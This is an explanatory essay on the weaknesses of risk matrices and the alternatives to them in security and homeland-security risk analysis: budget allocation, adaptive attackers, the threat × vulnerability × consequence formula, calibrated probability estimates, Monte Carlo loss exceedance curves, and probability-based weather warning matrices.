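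These reversals come more from a fault in the colours than from the correlation. TT virus was in a cell with frequencies above 0.1 and a severity of 10, so every product in that cell is at least 1. The yellow cell that held the 0.5 point has frequencies below 0.01 and a severity of 100, so every product there is below 1, as is every product in the other yellow cell. Any infection in either yellow cell would be a smaller risk than TT virus, whatever the correlation. A designer could have found the error by calculating the limits of the cells, and colours that followed the diagonals would have prevented it.

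The data also differ from Cox's example in shape. Expected loss is largest in the middle of Cox's falling line, whereas on the curve that Vatanpour and colleagues fitted, it is smallest at a frequency of about 1 in 15,000 and rises towards both ends. The study therefore did not test the arrangement that makes every comparison wrong, but it does show that a strong negative correlation can occur in practice without producing reversals.

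Twelve infections are too few to show how often matrices mislead, and the severity in each product was a matter of judgement. By these numbers TT virus is 30 times as large a risk as HIV, which has a severity of 100,000 and a frequency of one in a million. Someone who gave HIV a severity of ten million would reverse their order. The researchers also applied the frequency scale loosely, putting the virus HTLV, at 0.8 in a million, in the lowest category, which starts at one in a million.

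Cox's proof that a matrix can do worse than chance is sound, but the transfusion study gives no reason to think that matrices usually do. Vatanpour and colleagues oppose abandoning matrices. They want users to check how frequency and severity are related, then compare the ratings with calculated risks where data exist. A security team with rough estimates can do the same for its own register. Once it has those estimates, though, it can rank the risks directly and, as Pickering points out, doesn't need a matrix to do so.

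## From ranking risks to spending a security budget

Even if the company has estimated its expected losses well and ranked all its risks correctly, it can't tell from the ranking where to spend, because a large risk may be expensive to reduce and a smaller one cheap.

Suppose a company has a security budget of $100,000. It faces one red risk, with an expected loss of $100,000 a year, and two yellow risks, with expected losses of $40,000 a year each. The best measure against the red risk costs the whole budget and reduces the expected loss by only $10,000 a year, perhaps because the company has already bought the cheap protections. Each yellow risk has a measure that costs $50,000 and reduces the expected loss by $30,000 a year.

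| Choice | Cost | Risk removed per year | Expected loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $0 | $0 | $180,000 |
| Treat the red risk | $100,000 | $10,000 | $170,000 |
| Treat both yellow risks | $100,000 | $60,000 | $120,000 |

A company that starts with red risks and works down gets a sixth of the benefit it could have gotten. If every measure lasts five years, the yellow measures save $300,000 in total. The red one saves $50,000, half its price, so it wouldn't be worth buying even with an unlimited budget.

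According to Wall, a manager needs a clear definition of risk, a way to measure it, and the risk reduction and cost of each option. A matrix provides at most a rough version of the first two, which is why Cox argued that managers can't base a budget on its categories.

Ranking the measures by reduction per dollar, instead of ranking the risks, solves most of the problem. The yellow measures remove 60 cents a year per dollar spent, and the red one removes 10. But this ranking can fail when the company can't buy part of a measure. For example, a measure that costs $60,000 and removes $40,000 a year from another risk would rank first, at about 67 cents per dollar. Buying it would leave $40,000, too little for either yellow measure, so the company would remove $40,000 a year instead of $60,000. The safest method is to compare whole sets of measures that fit the budget.

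### Measures that affect several risks

Comparing sets also reveals measures that reduce many risks a little. Suppose that for $100,000 the company could give all staff security keys, small devices that they must plug in to log in. The keys would remove $5,000 a year from the red risk, $20,000 from each yellow one and $5,000 from each of seven green ones. The total is $80,000 a year, more than the two yellow measures would remove together. But a team that considers one risk at a time will never choose the keys. The red risk and both yellow ones each have a cheaper or stronger measure, and removing $5,000 a year from a green risk doesn't justify spending $100,000.

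In the National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010), which the US Congress requested, the committee thought terrorism and natural disasters were too different to combine in one measure of risk. It was more optimistic about using a single analysis to compare options for reducing risk, since one option may help against several dangers.

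The benefits of security measures can also overlap. If two email filters would each prevent $30,000 of fraud a year but block the same messages, buying both still prevents only $30,000.

One common rule for choosing security measures is to pick the set with the greatest benefit. Another is to score each measure and buy from the top of the list until the money runs out. In *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*, Cox (2009) found that the two rules conflict when the measures' uncertain benefits are correlated.

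Suppose the company can afford two of three measures. Two are detection tools that rely on the same supplier's data, so there is a 50% chance that both work and a 50% chance that neither does. Each saves $60,000 if it works. The third is staff training, which has an independent 50% chance of saving $50,000. The average savings are $30,000 for each tool and $25,000 for the training, so a priority list ranks the two tools first. Buying both tools saves $60,000 on average but has a 50% chance of saving nothing. Replacing one tool with the training lowers the average to $55,000 and the chance of saving nothing to 25%.

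A company that cares only about its average loss should still buy both tools, so in this case the objection depends on the company being risk-averse. The overlapping filters would mislead any company, whatever its attitude to risk. Cox counts vulnerability ratings and business risk matrices among the systems that ignore such correlations, and recommends portfolio optimisation, which means choosing a combination of measures as an investor chooses a combination of assets.

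### Attackers who choose their route

A burglar, unlike an earthquake, may look for the weakest building. Suppose an attacker could enter the company's network with a stolen password, through an unpatched server or by breaking into the office, with success probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1 respectively. The attacker knows these probabilities and tries only the route most likely to succeed among those still open.

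| Routes the company closes | Attacker's best chance | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | – |
| Server only | 0.6 | 0 |
| Password only | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Server and password | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Patching the server achieves nothing while the password route is open, but lowers the attacker's chance by 0.4 once that route is closed. So the company can't work out the patch's value from the server's rating of 0.5, even if that rating is exactly right. If each fix costs $100,000 and the company fixes the passwords first, the second $100,000 buys four times as much protection as the first. A company that judges each year's spending separately might be disappointed by the password fix and stop before patching the server.

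The patch is worth nothing only if the attacker is well informed. An attacker who picks at random among the open routes has an average chance of success of 0.4, and patching the server lowers it to 0.35. The patch is also worth something against an attacker who can try several routes in turn.

Brown, Carlyle and Wood, in *Optimizing Department of Homeland Security Defense Investments*, give a similar example with invented damage figures. In this extract, the defender can buy two measures, here called X and Y, against three possible attacks:

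| Measures bought | Cost | Damage from attack 1 | Damage from attack 2 | Damage from attack 3 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| X | 2 | 10 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| Y | 3 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| X and Y | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

Measure X halves the damage from attack 2, but on its own it doesn't help against an attacker who can switch to attack 1. Adding it to measure Y lowers the worst-case damage from 8 to 5. Brown and colleagues therefore look for the affordable set of measures that minimizes the damage from the attacker's best option. In their full model, the defender can also limit the damage after an attack.

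They assume that attackers see the defences, because a government can't hide such large investments from taxpayers, and so can't hide them from terrorists. This assumption is more plausible for a national vaccine stockpile than for a company's network settings. Still, Ebel and Mitra (2023) applied a two-sided model to computer security, adapting it from Cold War work on weapons deployment to study how attackers and defenders invest against each other.

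### Threat × vulnerability × consequence

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, US agencies often calculated terrorism risk as threat × vulnerability × consequence. Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that an attack succeeds if it occurs, and consequence is the loss if it succeeds. A 10% threat, a 50% vulnerability and a consequence of $20 million give a risk of $1 million. The product is the expected loss, with the probability of a successful attack split into two factors.

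The formula uses quantities on ratio scales, so it avoids the problems of multiplying ranks. But Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, objected that it ignores correlations between the factors, the resulting risks don't add up properly, the scores can't show how best to divide a budget, and the inputs are subjective and ambiguous.

Multiplying average threat by average vulnerability can produce large errors when the two are correlated. Suppose analysts think a site's guards are equally likely to be good or bad. If the guards are good, the chance of an attack (the threat) is 2%, and the chance that an attack would succeed (the vulnerability) is 10%. If they are bad, the vulnerability is 90%, and the threat is 18% because attackers watch the site before deciding whether to attack. The average threat is 10% and the average vulnerability is 50%, which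 multiply to 5%. The actual chance of a successful attack is the average of 0.2% and 16.2%, or 8.2%.

Analysts can correct this by estimating vulnerability only for cases where an attack occurs, which gives 82%. The National Research Council accepts that such conditional estimates can in principle be multiplied. But the formula still leaves out feedback. When an agency improves the guards at one site, it changes the threat there and perhaps at every other site.

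Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, considered expected consequences a useful first indicator of terrorism risk. Brown and Cox (2011) replied in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, pointing out that attackers may react to the analysis itself. Suppose analysts rank five attacks by likelihood, and the attacker avoids the top two as too well defended and the bottom two as too likely to fail. The attacker then chooses the middle one, so the two attacks ranked most likely do not happen.

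Secrecy doesn't solve the problem, because attackers can also learn things that the defender doesn't know. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people. The defender can cut the deaths from B to 100,000, or spread the budget and cut the deaths from either attack to 200,000. B looks like the attacker's obvious choice, so defending against B seems best. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work. There is a 40% chance that it wouldn't, and the attacker would then switch to A. The expected deaths are:

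| Defence | Attacker can't test B | Attacker can test B |
|---|---|---|
| All spent on B | 60,000 | 180,000 |
| Split between A and B | 120,000 | 144,000 |

Without any defence, an attacker who can test B would kill 720,000 people on average. Against this attacker, concentrating the budget on B saves 540,000 lives and splitting it saves 576,000. Brown and Cox recommend that a defender who doesn't know what the attacker can learn limit the worst expected loss, which here means splitting the budget. This rule is cautious, because a defender who thinks there is less than a 62.5% chance that the attacker can test B would lose fewer lives on average by concentrating on B.

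Past data can mislead the defender as well. Brown and Cox invented these records:

| Attackers | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

B works about twice as often as A for both kinds of attacker, but A seems four times as likely to succeed in the totals because ordinary attackers carried out nearly all the B attacks. A defender who has only the totals would therefore protect against A. If better defences against A drive attackers to B, each kind of attacker will succeed about twice as often as before.

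Ezell replied that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't prove that other methods would work at full scale. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, Brown and Cox (2011) answer that analysts can't take account of knowledge they lack, and that one counterexample refutes a general claim. They are right about the logic, but the examples don't show how often the formula misleads in practice. As for scale, Brown and colleagues could point to more than a hundred studies of real infrastructure by students and staff at the Naval Postgraduate School, which they say motivated and validated their approach.

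### What the 2010 review found

The National Research Council committee examined six of the Department of Homeland Security's risk models and processes. It considered threat, vulnerability and consequence a sound way to break down a problem, but concluded that the department shouldn't simply multiply them to estimate terrorism risk, because they depend on each other. It recommended modeling attackers who respond to what they see, instead of assigning fixed probabilities to attacks.

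The committee had few complaints about the department's models for floods, earthquakes and hurricanes, which were close to the state of the art and backed by extensive data and tests against real events. The product formula often works for a flood because the river doesn't respond to the levee. For most of the department's other analyses, the committee advised "only low confidence" until the department fixed the problems.

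Several of those problems concerned spending. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which awards the department's grants, gave threat a weight of 20% and consequence 80% in most of its risk-based programmes. It set vulnerability to 1 for every applicant, partly because it lacked the staff and time to assess each one. Population dominated the remaining terms, so the formula nearly ranked applicants by population. Many of the grants were meant to reduce vulnerability, but the formula didn't account for differences in it. The committee still thought FEMA had run the programmes reasonably, given its political constraints, and asked it to be open about using population.

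Another method averaged experts' scores for fences, gates and other protections into a regional index. In an example for downtown Chicago, improvements raised the index from 52.48 to 68.78, and the presenters called this a 31.06% decrease in vulnerability. The committee asked what had fallen by 31%, since nobody had shown that expected losses or casualties would fall by that much. It added that errors of 20% could reverse the order of the two values, giving 63 before the improvements and 55 after.

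The Port Authority of New York and New Jersey used a tool called TRAM (Terrorism Risk Assessment and Measurement) to compare protective measures. For benefit-cost analysis, TRAM showed only how each measure would change the ranking of the risks, which the committee warned could mislead. A measure that cuts the largest risk from 100 to 60 leaves the ranking unchanged if the next largest is 50. A measure that cuts a risk from 51 to 49 moves it below a risk of 50, although the reduction is only 2 instead of 40.

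The review is sixteen years old, so it can't show how the department works today. The committee criticised the department for relying too heavily on complex quantitative models and stated that good risk analysis doesn't always have to be quantitative. *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* takes a middle position, preferring simple quantitative models that managers then review.

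### Ranking as a first filter

Defenders of ranking can reply that they meant it only to select the risks that deserve a closer look, not to set the budget. Ezell and colleagues, in a later book version of their paper, quote Michael Chertoff, the Secretary of Homeland Security in 2006, who wanted to prioritise risks and then spend cost-effectively. *Risk Analysis for Critical Asset Protection* (McGill, Ayyub and Kaminskiy, 2007) similarly proposes a five-phase method that ends with benefit-cost analysis.

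That is a good reply if the closer look happens. The department's screening of chemical plants required one. Of more than 29,000 sites that held dangerous chemicals above set amounts, the department picked out about 6,400 for regulation and sorted them into four preliminary tiers. Each of these sites then needed its own vulnerability assessment and security plan. The committee couldn't establish exactly how the department had defined risk, but the ratings seemed to depend almost entirely on possible casualties.

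Screening sites by potential casualties has an advantage over screening by likelihood of attack when attackers choose their targets. Some attackers may turn to the about 22,600 unregulated sites, but if the screening was accurate, they can do less harm there. Screening by likelihood lacks this protection because the attackers' response changes the likelihoods.

A company can also drop risks that are too small to justify the cost of a measure against them alone, but it should still look for measures that pay for themselves by reducing many small risks at once, as the security keys do.

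Ranking risks by size is sometimes enough to decide what to spend on. If every measure costs the same and removes the same share of its risk, without affecting other risks or the attackers' choices, the largest risk is also the best one to treat. Routine software patching may come close to meeting these conditions when each patch takes similar effort and removes its flaw completely, at least against automated attacks that don't adapt to the defences.

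When an attacker can choose among routes, the filter has to keep every route that gives the attacker a better chance of success than the company is willing to accept. To bring the attacker's best chance down to 0.1, the company must study both the passwords and the server. If it studies only the top-ranked route, it won't discover that fixing both is worth five times as much as fixing the passwords alone.

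The Port Authority took the further step in one project to protect a facility against a bomb. A simulation showed that the damage could be worse than the authority's engineers had expected. The TRAM team then estimated how much risk various combinations of reinforcement and physical security would remove, and the authority's leaders chose one that fit their budget and the risk they were willing to accept.

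## Probabilities in place of scores

To compare security measures by the risk they remove, a team needs a probability and a loss for each risk. A company with few past incidents has to get both from its experts' judgement. Hubbard and Seiersen argue that the people who now rate risks as "medium" can estimate these numbers directly after training.

### Confidence without better decisions

Critics of scoring methods mainly complain that the methods make people more confident in their decisions without making the decisions better. Hubbard (2024), in *The Failure of Risk Management and How to Fix It*, calls this the "analysis placebo" and cites four psychological studies. Tsai, Klayman and Hastie (2008) found that people's confidence rose more than their accuracy when they received more information. Heath and Gonzalez (1995) found that talking to others before deciding alone made people more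 confident but did not improve their decisions. Kassin and Fong (1999) studied training people to spot lies in interrogations, and Andreassen (1990) studied using news to predict share prices.

None of the four studies tested a risk matrix. A risk workshop may well have the same effect, since it involves extra information and a lot of conversation, but building a spreadsheet model may too. A team's confidence is therefore not evidence for either method.

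Hubbard and Seiersen also rely on surveys of security professionals. According to *Reducing cybersecurity risk* (2016), a review of their book in Analytics, they concluded that many decision-makers choose methods that make them feel more confident without improving performance, and then don't measure how good their forecasts are. (The reviewer, Doug Samuelson, had written an earlier article with Hubbard on the same theme.) The book's second edition introduces a long chapter of replies to objections with another survey of the profession. Surveys can show which methods people use and what they think of them, but showing that a method doesn't improve performance requires comparing its forecasts with what happened.

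The argument about feedback is stronger. Hubbard cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who found that people learn from experience only when feedback is consistent, fast and unambiguous. Security teams seldom get feedback like that, so someone can rate risks for twenty years without getting better at it. Suppose a company estimates a 5% chance of a serious breach each year, and the true figure is 20%. A year without a breach was 80% likely anyway, so the company learns almost nothing from it.

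Hubbard also cites Paul Meehl, who assessed 150 studies comparing experts with statistical models, and Philip Tetlock, who tracked more than 82,000 forecasts by 284 experts over 20 years. In both, simple formulas did at least as well as the experts. But these results also favour formulas over experts who answer in percentages, so Hubbard and Seiersen's proposal depends heavily on how well they can train and correct the people who make the estimates.

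### From a matrix entry to a loss curve

*How to Measure Anything in Cybersecurity Risk* replaces each part of the risk matrix, as O'Reilly's *Risk Matrices, Lie Factors, Misconceptions, and Other Obstacles to Measuring Risk* explains. A probability replaces the likelihood score, a monetary range replaces the severity score, and a curve replaces the colour.

The team first defines an event and a period precisely enough that everyone could later agree whether the event happened, such as "In the next 12 months, an outsider copies the records of at least 1,000 customers." "Data breach" is too vague, because one person might count a lost laptop and another might not. The team then estimates the probability of the event it defined, say 5%.

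Next, the team gives a 90% interval for the loss if the event happens. An interval of $1 million to $10 million means the team thinks there is a 5% chance that a theft would cost less than $1 million and a 5% chance that it would cost more than $10 million.

To turn the interval into a full distribution, the team can assume that losses are lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve. This suits losses that can't fall below zero and are occasionally very large. Two numbers define the curve:

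μ = (ln 1,000,000 + ln 10,000,000) ÷ 2 ≈ 14.97

σ = (ln 10,000,000 − ln 1,000,000) ÷ 3.29 ≈ 0.70

The figure 3.29 is the width, in standard deviations, of the middle 90% of a bell curve. The median loss is e^μ, or about $3.16 million. The mean is e^(μ + σ²/2), or about $4.04 million, which is higher than the median because a few very large losses raise it. A team that used the midpoint of the interval, $5.5 million, would overstate the mean by 36%.

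The expected annual loss is 5% × $4.04 million, or about $202,000. The small company's original matrix would rate this risk yellow (low likelihood, high severity), the same as its payment fraud, which has an expected loss of $30,000.

The simplest model in the book stops at an average like this one. The next, according to O'Reilly's *The Rapid Risk Audit*, adds a Monte Carlo simulation, which randomly generates thousands of possible years. Both models run in an ordinary spreadsheet. For each simulated year, the spreadsheet draws a random number between 0 and 1, and the theft happens if the number is below 0.05. A second random number sets the size of the loss. If it is 0.80, for example, the loss is $5.7 million, the amount that 80% of thefts would stay below. The spreadsheet does the same for every other risk, adds up the year's losses and repeats the process perhaps 10,000 times.

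The team can then calculate the share of years in which the total exceeded $1 million, $5 million or any other amount. Plotting these shares against the amounts gives a loss exceedance curve. The company can compare this curve with its risk tolerance, a second curve that shows the largest chance of each loss its directors will accept.

Suppose the company's only other large risk is the 20% chance of losing $2 million to ransomware, and that it is independent of the theft. The company could also buy better backups, which would halve the chance of the ransomware loss. These are some points on its curves:

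| Loss in one year | Theft alone | Theft and ransomware | Both, with better backups | Directors' limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than $1 million | 4.75% | 23.8% | 14.3% | 15% |
| More than $5 million | 1.3% | 1.6% | 1.4% | 2% |
| More than $10 million | 0.25% | 0.29% | 0.27% | 0.5% |

The company is over its limit for losses above $1 million, and the backups would bring it back within the limit. They would also reduce expected loss by $200,000 a year, which the company can compare with their price. Hubbard similarly ranks measures in his example by their annual "return on mitigation".

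Ransomware has twice the expected loss of the theft. But almost all the chance of losing more than $5 million comes from the theft, because ransomware alone never costs more than $2 million in this example. Directors who mainly fear ruin might therefore want to deal with the theft first, even though both the expected losses and the colours (red for ransomware, yellow for theft) rank ransomware higher.

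Simulation also adds some noise. Only about 29 of 10,000 simulated years have losses above $10 million, and another run might easily produce 24 or 34. The team can reduce this noise by simulating more years, but that won't correct a bad estimate of the 5% or of the interval.

Others in the profession recommend similar methods. *From Measurement to Management*, published by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security managers, describes the same sequence of expert estimates, simulation and curve as relatively straightforward. *From Heatmaps to Histograms* (Martin-Vegue, 2026) is a book-length guide to measuring cyber risk with probabilities and ranges.

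### Training and checking the estimators

People are calibrated if the things they call 90% likely happen about 90% of the time. Likewise, about nine in ten of their 90% intervals contain the true value. Most people are bad at this but can learn to be very good at it, according to Hubbard and Seiersen's summary of the research, given in O'Reilly's *Calibrated Estimates*.

Hubbard's figures come from more than 2,000 people trained by his firm, which sells this kind of service. Before training, their 90% intervals for general-knowledge questions contained the right answer only 55% of the time. After training, the figure was 86%, which is still slightly overconfident. The questions didn't cover computer security, although Hubbard reports that training also improves people's real-world estimates.

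In one exercise in the training, the estimator chooses between two imaginary bets. They can win $1,000 if the true value falls within the interval, or spin a wheel that pays $1,000 nine times out of ten. Someone who prefers the wheel doesn't believe the interval is 90% likely to contain the true value, and should widen it until the two bets seem equally good.

The size of the error that training removes can be worked out for the theft. Suppose the estimator's interval of $1 million to $10 million has the right centre but is too narrow, as it would be for a typical person before or after training:

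| Share of such intervals that contain the true loss | Mean loss per theft | Expected annual loss | Yearly chance of a theft costing over $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (perfect calibration) | $4.04 million | $202,000 | 0.25% |
| 86% (after training) | $4.29 million | $214,000 | 0.35% |
| 55% (before training) | $10.1 million | $505,000 | 1.1% |

An untrained estimator would understate the expected loss by a factor of 2.5 and the chance of the largest losses by a factor of 4.5. A company that buys simulation software but doesn't train its estimators therefore leaves out the more important part of the method.

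A short test can reveal this kind of overconfidence. On a ten-question test that asks for 90% confidence intervals, a perfectly calibrated person's intervals contain seven or fewer of the answers only about 7% of the time. Someone whose intervals are right 55% of the time scores that low about 90% of the time.

Experts also judge the same scenario inconsistently. Hubbard's firm has collected more than 30,000 probability estimates from analysts in several organisations, including over 2,000 pairs in which the same person judged the same scenario twice. Inconsistency explained 21% of the variation in the answers. To remove it, the firm uses the "lens method", which fits a statistical formula to an expert's judgements and then replaces the expert with the formula. The formula always gives the same answer to the same scenario, and Hubbard cites studies in several fields in which the method reduced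 errors.

When several people estimate the same probability, a plain average may not be the best way to combine their estimates. In Hubbard's data, when three calibrated people each gave a statement a 70% chance of being true, it was true 82% of the time. This makes sense if their evidence only partly overlapped. The right combined estimate would be 70% if they had exactly the same evidence, and about 93% if their evidence were completely independent and the statement had started at even odds. Three colleagues on a security team who have all read the same threat report are probably closer to the first case, so 82% would probably be too high for them.

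### How people read matrices

Hubbard and Seiersen's case is mostly about the people who produce ratings. Two sets of randomised studies looked at the people who read them.

In *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (2021), Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues used the five likelihood bands of the UK's National Risk Register, each about five times as likely as the one before. In the first experiment, 1,426 UK adults saw invented flood risks, either in a short text or in one of three matrices: a standard one, one with square cells, and a "logarithmic" one whose cells grow towards the top right. They then answered 18 questions comparing risks, such as which of two measures had reduced a likelihood more.

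| Format | Average score out of 18 |
|---|---|
| Standard matrix | 7.60 |
| Matrix with square cells | 7.20 |
| Logarithmic matrix | 7.75 |
| Text | 7.21 |

Only the logarithmic matrix was significantly better than text, by about half a question. Readers could find a risk's likelihood and impact on the grid, and averaged almost 7 out of 8 on simple questions of that kind, but they had trouble comparing the sizes of the steps.

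The second experiment, with 1,273 new participants, also varied the numbers on the axes. Some people saw the levels labelled 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. Sutherland and colleagues told both groups that each level was five times as great as the one before. The average score was 7.61 with the first set of labels and 10.39 with the second. The improvement remained when the researchers left out the questions that people could answer by reading the ratio off the axis.

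The shape of the cells mattered much less. The Winton Centre's figure of 11 out of 18 comes from the logarithmic matrix with the steeper labels and explanations printed on the axes. But people who got the steeper labels in plain text, with a separate key, averaged 10.91. Most of the benefit thus came from numbers that showed the ratios, and people didn't need a grid to get it.

More participants preferred the 1 to 5 labels (42%) than the 1 to 625 labels that helped them (35%), although those who had used the 1 to 625 labels liked them about as much as the familiar ones. This fits Hubbard and Seiersen's warning that comfort with a method is a poor guide to its performance.

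Ruri Proto and colleagues (2023) studied colour and, according to the Winton Centre, found that people were biased towards moving a risk from one colour to another. Highly numerate people showed this bias most. The small company's matrix shows how much the bias could cost. One measure would cut the chance of a $500,000 loss from 51% to 49%, which turns the risk from red to yellow and saves $10,000 on average. Another would cut the chance of a similar loss from 49% to 12%, which leaves the risk yellow but saves $185,000 on average. A manager who wants to see fewer red cells will choose the first. The Winton Centre recommends leaving colour out when the aim is to inform people rather than persuade them.

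Both sets of studies compare ways of presenting a matrix, and Sutherland and colleagues also compare matrices with text. Neither tested loss exceedance curves, so they can't show that readers would understand a curve better. Most participants had never worked with matrices, and those who had did comparatively well with the standard design. Readers may also struggle with loss exceedance curves, which often have a logarithmic axis for the loss. Sutherland and colleagues cite a survey in which 56% of professional ecologists correctly read graphs with two logarithmic axes, compared with 93% for ordinary axes.

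### Evidence on outcomes

Neither Hubbard nor the defenders of matrices cite a study that compares breaches and losses at companies that use matrices with those at similar companies that use probabilities. The closest study on Hubbard's list is from the oil industry. Simpson, Lamb and colleagues (2000) interviewed decision-makers in most of the companies operating in the UK North Sea, ranked the companies by the sophistication of their decision analysis, and compared this ranking with several rankings of business performance. Even a strong correlation would be hard to interpret, because successful companies can afford more analysts.

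A study comparing breach rates under matrices and probabilities would have to be very large. Suppose companies that use matrices have a 5% chance of a serious breach each year, and switching to probabilities lowers it to 4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, researchers would need about 6,700 company-years in each group. They would also have to persuade the companies to report their breaches honestly. More broadly, the National Academies' *Foundational Cybersecurity Research* (2017) found that security research struggles to validate its approaches and that its experimental design falls below scientific standards.

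An easier test would compare forecasts instead of breaches. Researchers could ask two groups of analysts to rate the likelihood of the same hundred events, one using categories and the other probabilities, and check a year later which group had ranked the events better. This would test whether probabilities capture information that categories leave out, though it would not measure losses.

### Sparse data and changing attackers

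Security teams often object that they don't have enough data for probabilities. Hubbard responds by asking which problems of quantitative methods unaided intuition solves. A team that rates data theft "low" has no more data than a team that writes 5%. This reply is fair, but it shows only that risk matrices suffer from the same lack of data.

O'Reilly's *Reducing Uncertainty with Bayesian Methods* describes how to start from what an expert already believes and revise it as observations arrive. Suppose the team decides that its 5% estimate deserves as much weight as 20 company-years of experience with one theft. It then learns that 30 similar companies had six thefts in total over two years. The combined record is seven thefts in 80 company-years, so a handful of observations raises the estimate from 5% to 8.75%.

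Years without a theft also affect the estimate. If the team had instead found no theft in ten years of its own records, the estimate would have fallen to one in 30, or 3.3%. This works only if the company would have noticed a theft. Analytics points out that the most important fact about a surveillance system is what it can't detect, and recommends hiring friendly hackers to find out.

Teams can also check their estimates of rare events sooner by checking many at once. Suppose a register contains 40 independent risks, each with an estimated 5% chance of occurring in a year. If the estimates are right, the company should expect two of the events in a year, and the chance of five or more is only 5%. If the true chances are 15%, the chance of five or more is 74%. One year is therefore often enough to expose a threefold error across the register, but not to show which estimates are wrong.

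Attackers who adapt are a more serious difficulty because they can switch routes and make last year's estimates wrong. The company can reduce this problem if it defines the event by its result ("an outsider copies customer records") instead of its route, and makes a new estimate for each set of defences it might buy. Somebody still has to judge how attackers would respond to those defences, and training on general-knowledge questions doesn't teach that.

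Attackers can also cause several kinds of loss in the same year. The company's curve is based on the assumption that theft and ransomware are independent, but ransomware gangs often steal data before they lock the files. If every theft happened in a year when ransomware also struck, the expected loss would stay the same, but the chance of losing more than $5 million would rise from 1.6% to about 2.6%, above the directors' limit of 2%. A simulation can include this link if the team thinks of it, but a spreadsheet that draws each risk separately will leave it out, and nothing in the curve will show that it is missing.

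The strongest objection about false precision is that a smooth curve built from forty rough estimates can make people forget how rough they were, even if each estimate is given as a range. Sutherland and colleagues acknowledge a similar danger in their own labels, since a number like 625 might make an imprecise assessment look exact, but they consider vague words the greater risk. A team can guard against both by drawing the curve several times, with cautious and optimistic inputs and with independent and linked losses. If every curve leads to the same decision, the roughness of the estimates doesn't matter to that decision.

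### The case for keeping matrices

Julian Talbot, who carries out security risk assessments, defends the matrix as one step in a longer process. *Yet another article about risk matrices* (Talbot, 2023) complains that critics choose badly designed matrices and examine them in isolation. In Talbot's own work, he first researches the threat and rates the attackers' intent and capability, then uses the matrix near the end. Under ISO 31000, the international standard for risk management, the organisation then evaluates each risk before deciding how to treat it. On this account, nobody who follows the process allocates money by colour, so Cox's objection about budgets applies only to people who misuse the matrix.

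Talbot is right that a good process can make up for a poor risk matrix. But careful inputs make the matrix less useful, because whoever evaluates the risks later has to recover the information it left out.

Talbot also blames some of the reported failures on vague descriptions of risk. "Well-control issues", from the drilling example of Thomas and colleagues, covers many causes and consequences, and Talbot argues that no tool could assess it. Vague descriptions harm every method, but they don't explain the unstable rankings in that test, because Thomas and colleagues gave each risk a definite probability and cost and changed only the category boundaries.

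Talbot addresses poor resolution from experience, reporting that lists of more than 200 risks usually shrink to between 30 and 50 once grouped, and that treating the top ten well typically deals with the next 20 too. If that holds generally, a team needs the matrix only to find roughly the right ten. But Talbot gives no data to support this, and merging risks also changes their ratings, as the drilling example showed.

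Talbot also argues that many successful organisations use risk matrices. Many unsuccessful ones do too, and Talbot found no evidence that matrices help or hurt an organisation's survival. Both sides have a commercial interest in this dispute, since Talbot's article promotes software for customising matrices and Hubbard's firm sells the alternative.

Talbot's case is convincing for some purposes. Few people would run a simulation to plan a business trip or to decide how warehouse staff should lift boxes, and a matrix takes almost no time or money. It can also get people from different departments talking about the same list, though Talbot notes that hardly anyone has studied this benefit. Heath and Gonzalez's result is a reason for caution, because the conversations in their studies raised confidence without improving decisions. But a risk workshop may also bring up a danger that most participants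 hadn't thought of, which is valuable however they rate it. Participants can write down their own estimates before the discussion so that they don't all drift towards the first opinion.

Talbot often reminds critics that Cox recommended caution and careful explanation, not abolition. In his talk, Hubbard quotes several of Cox's harshest sentences but omits that recommendation. He also quotes Thomas and colleagues, who did conclude that nobody should use matrices for decisions of any consequence. Even sympathetic readers have found the campaign overdone. In an otherwise admiring review of Hubbard and Seiersen's book, Richard Austin complained that some of it amounts to telling opponents they don't understand statistics.

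### Weather warnings from a matrix

The Australian meteorologists Taggart and Wilke (2025) show in *Warnings based on risk matrices* that a matrix can also be built on probabilities. They accept that Cox and, later, Ball and Watt (2013) found serious problems with how people usually use matrices. Weather services still like them because a matrix gives forecasters a simple rule for choosing between a yellow, an orange and a red warning.

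In an ordinary matrix, the forecaster must put each hazard in one cell, but no single cell is right when a storm might bring moderate, severe or extreme rain. Taggart and Wilke instead ask for a probability category in every column, with each column containing the next. Their example for Sydney has columns for more than 100 mm of rain in a day, more than 150 mm and more than 200 mm. The probability categories have boundaries at 10%, 40% and 70%. The forecaster marks one cell per column, and the most serious colour among the marked cells becomes the warning.

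Separate severity columns can miss a warning that overlapping columns would catch. Suppose moderate, severe and extreme rain each have a 9% chance, so the chance of at least moderate rain is 27%. With separate columns, all three are "unlikely" (under 10%), and nobody gets a warning, although an 11% chance of moderate rain with no chance of anything worse would produce a yellow one. With overlapping columns, the forecaster has to enter 27% for moderate rain or worse, which produces the yellow warning.

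Two rules also govern the colours. The left column and the bottom row must carry no warning, much as in Cox's theorem, and the warning level can never fall as a hazard becomes more likely or more severe. Taggart and Wilke point out that the UK Met Office's published matrix breaks the first rule. Read literally, it would keep a yellow warning in force permanently, because severe weather is always at least "unlikely". In practice, the Met Office requires some minimum probability before issuing a warning.

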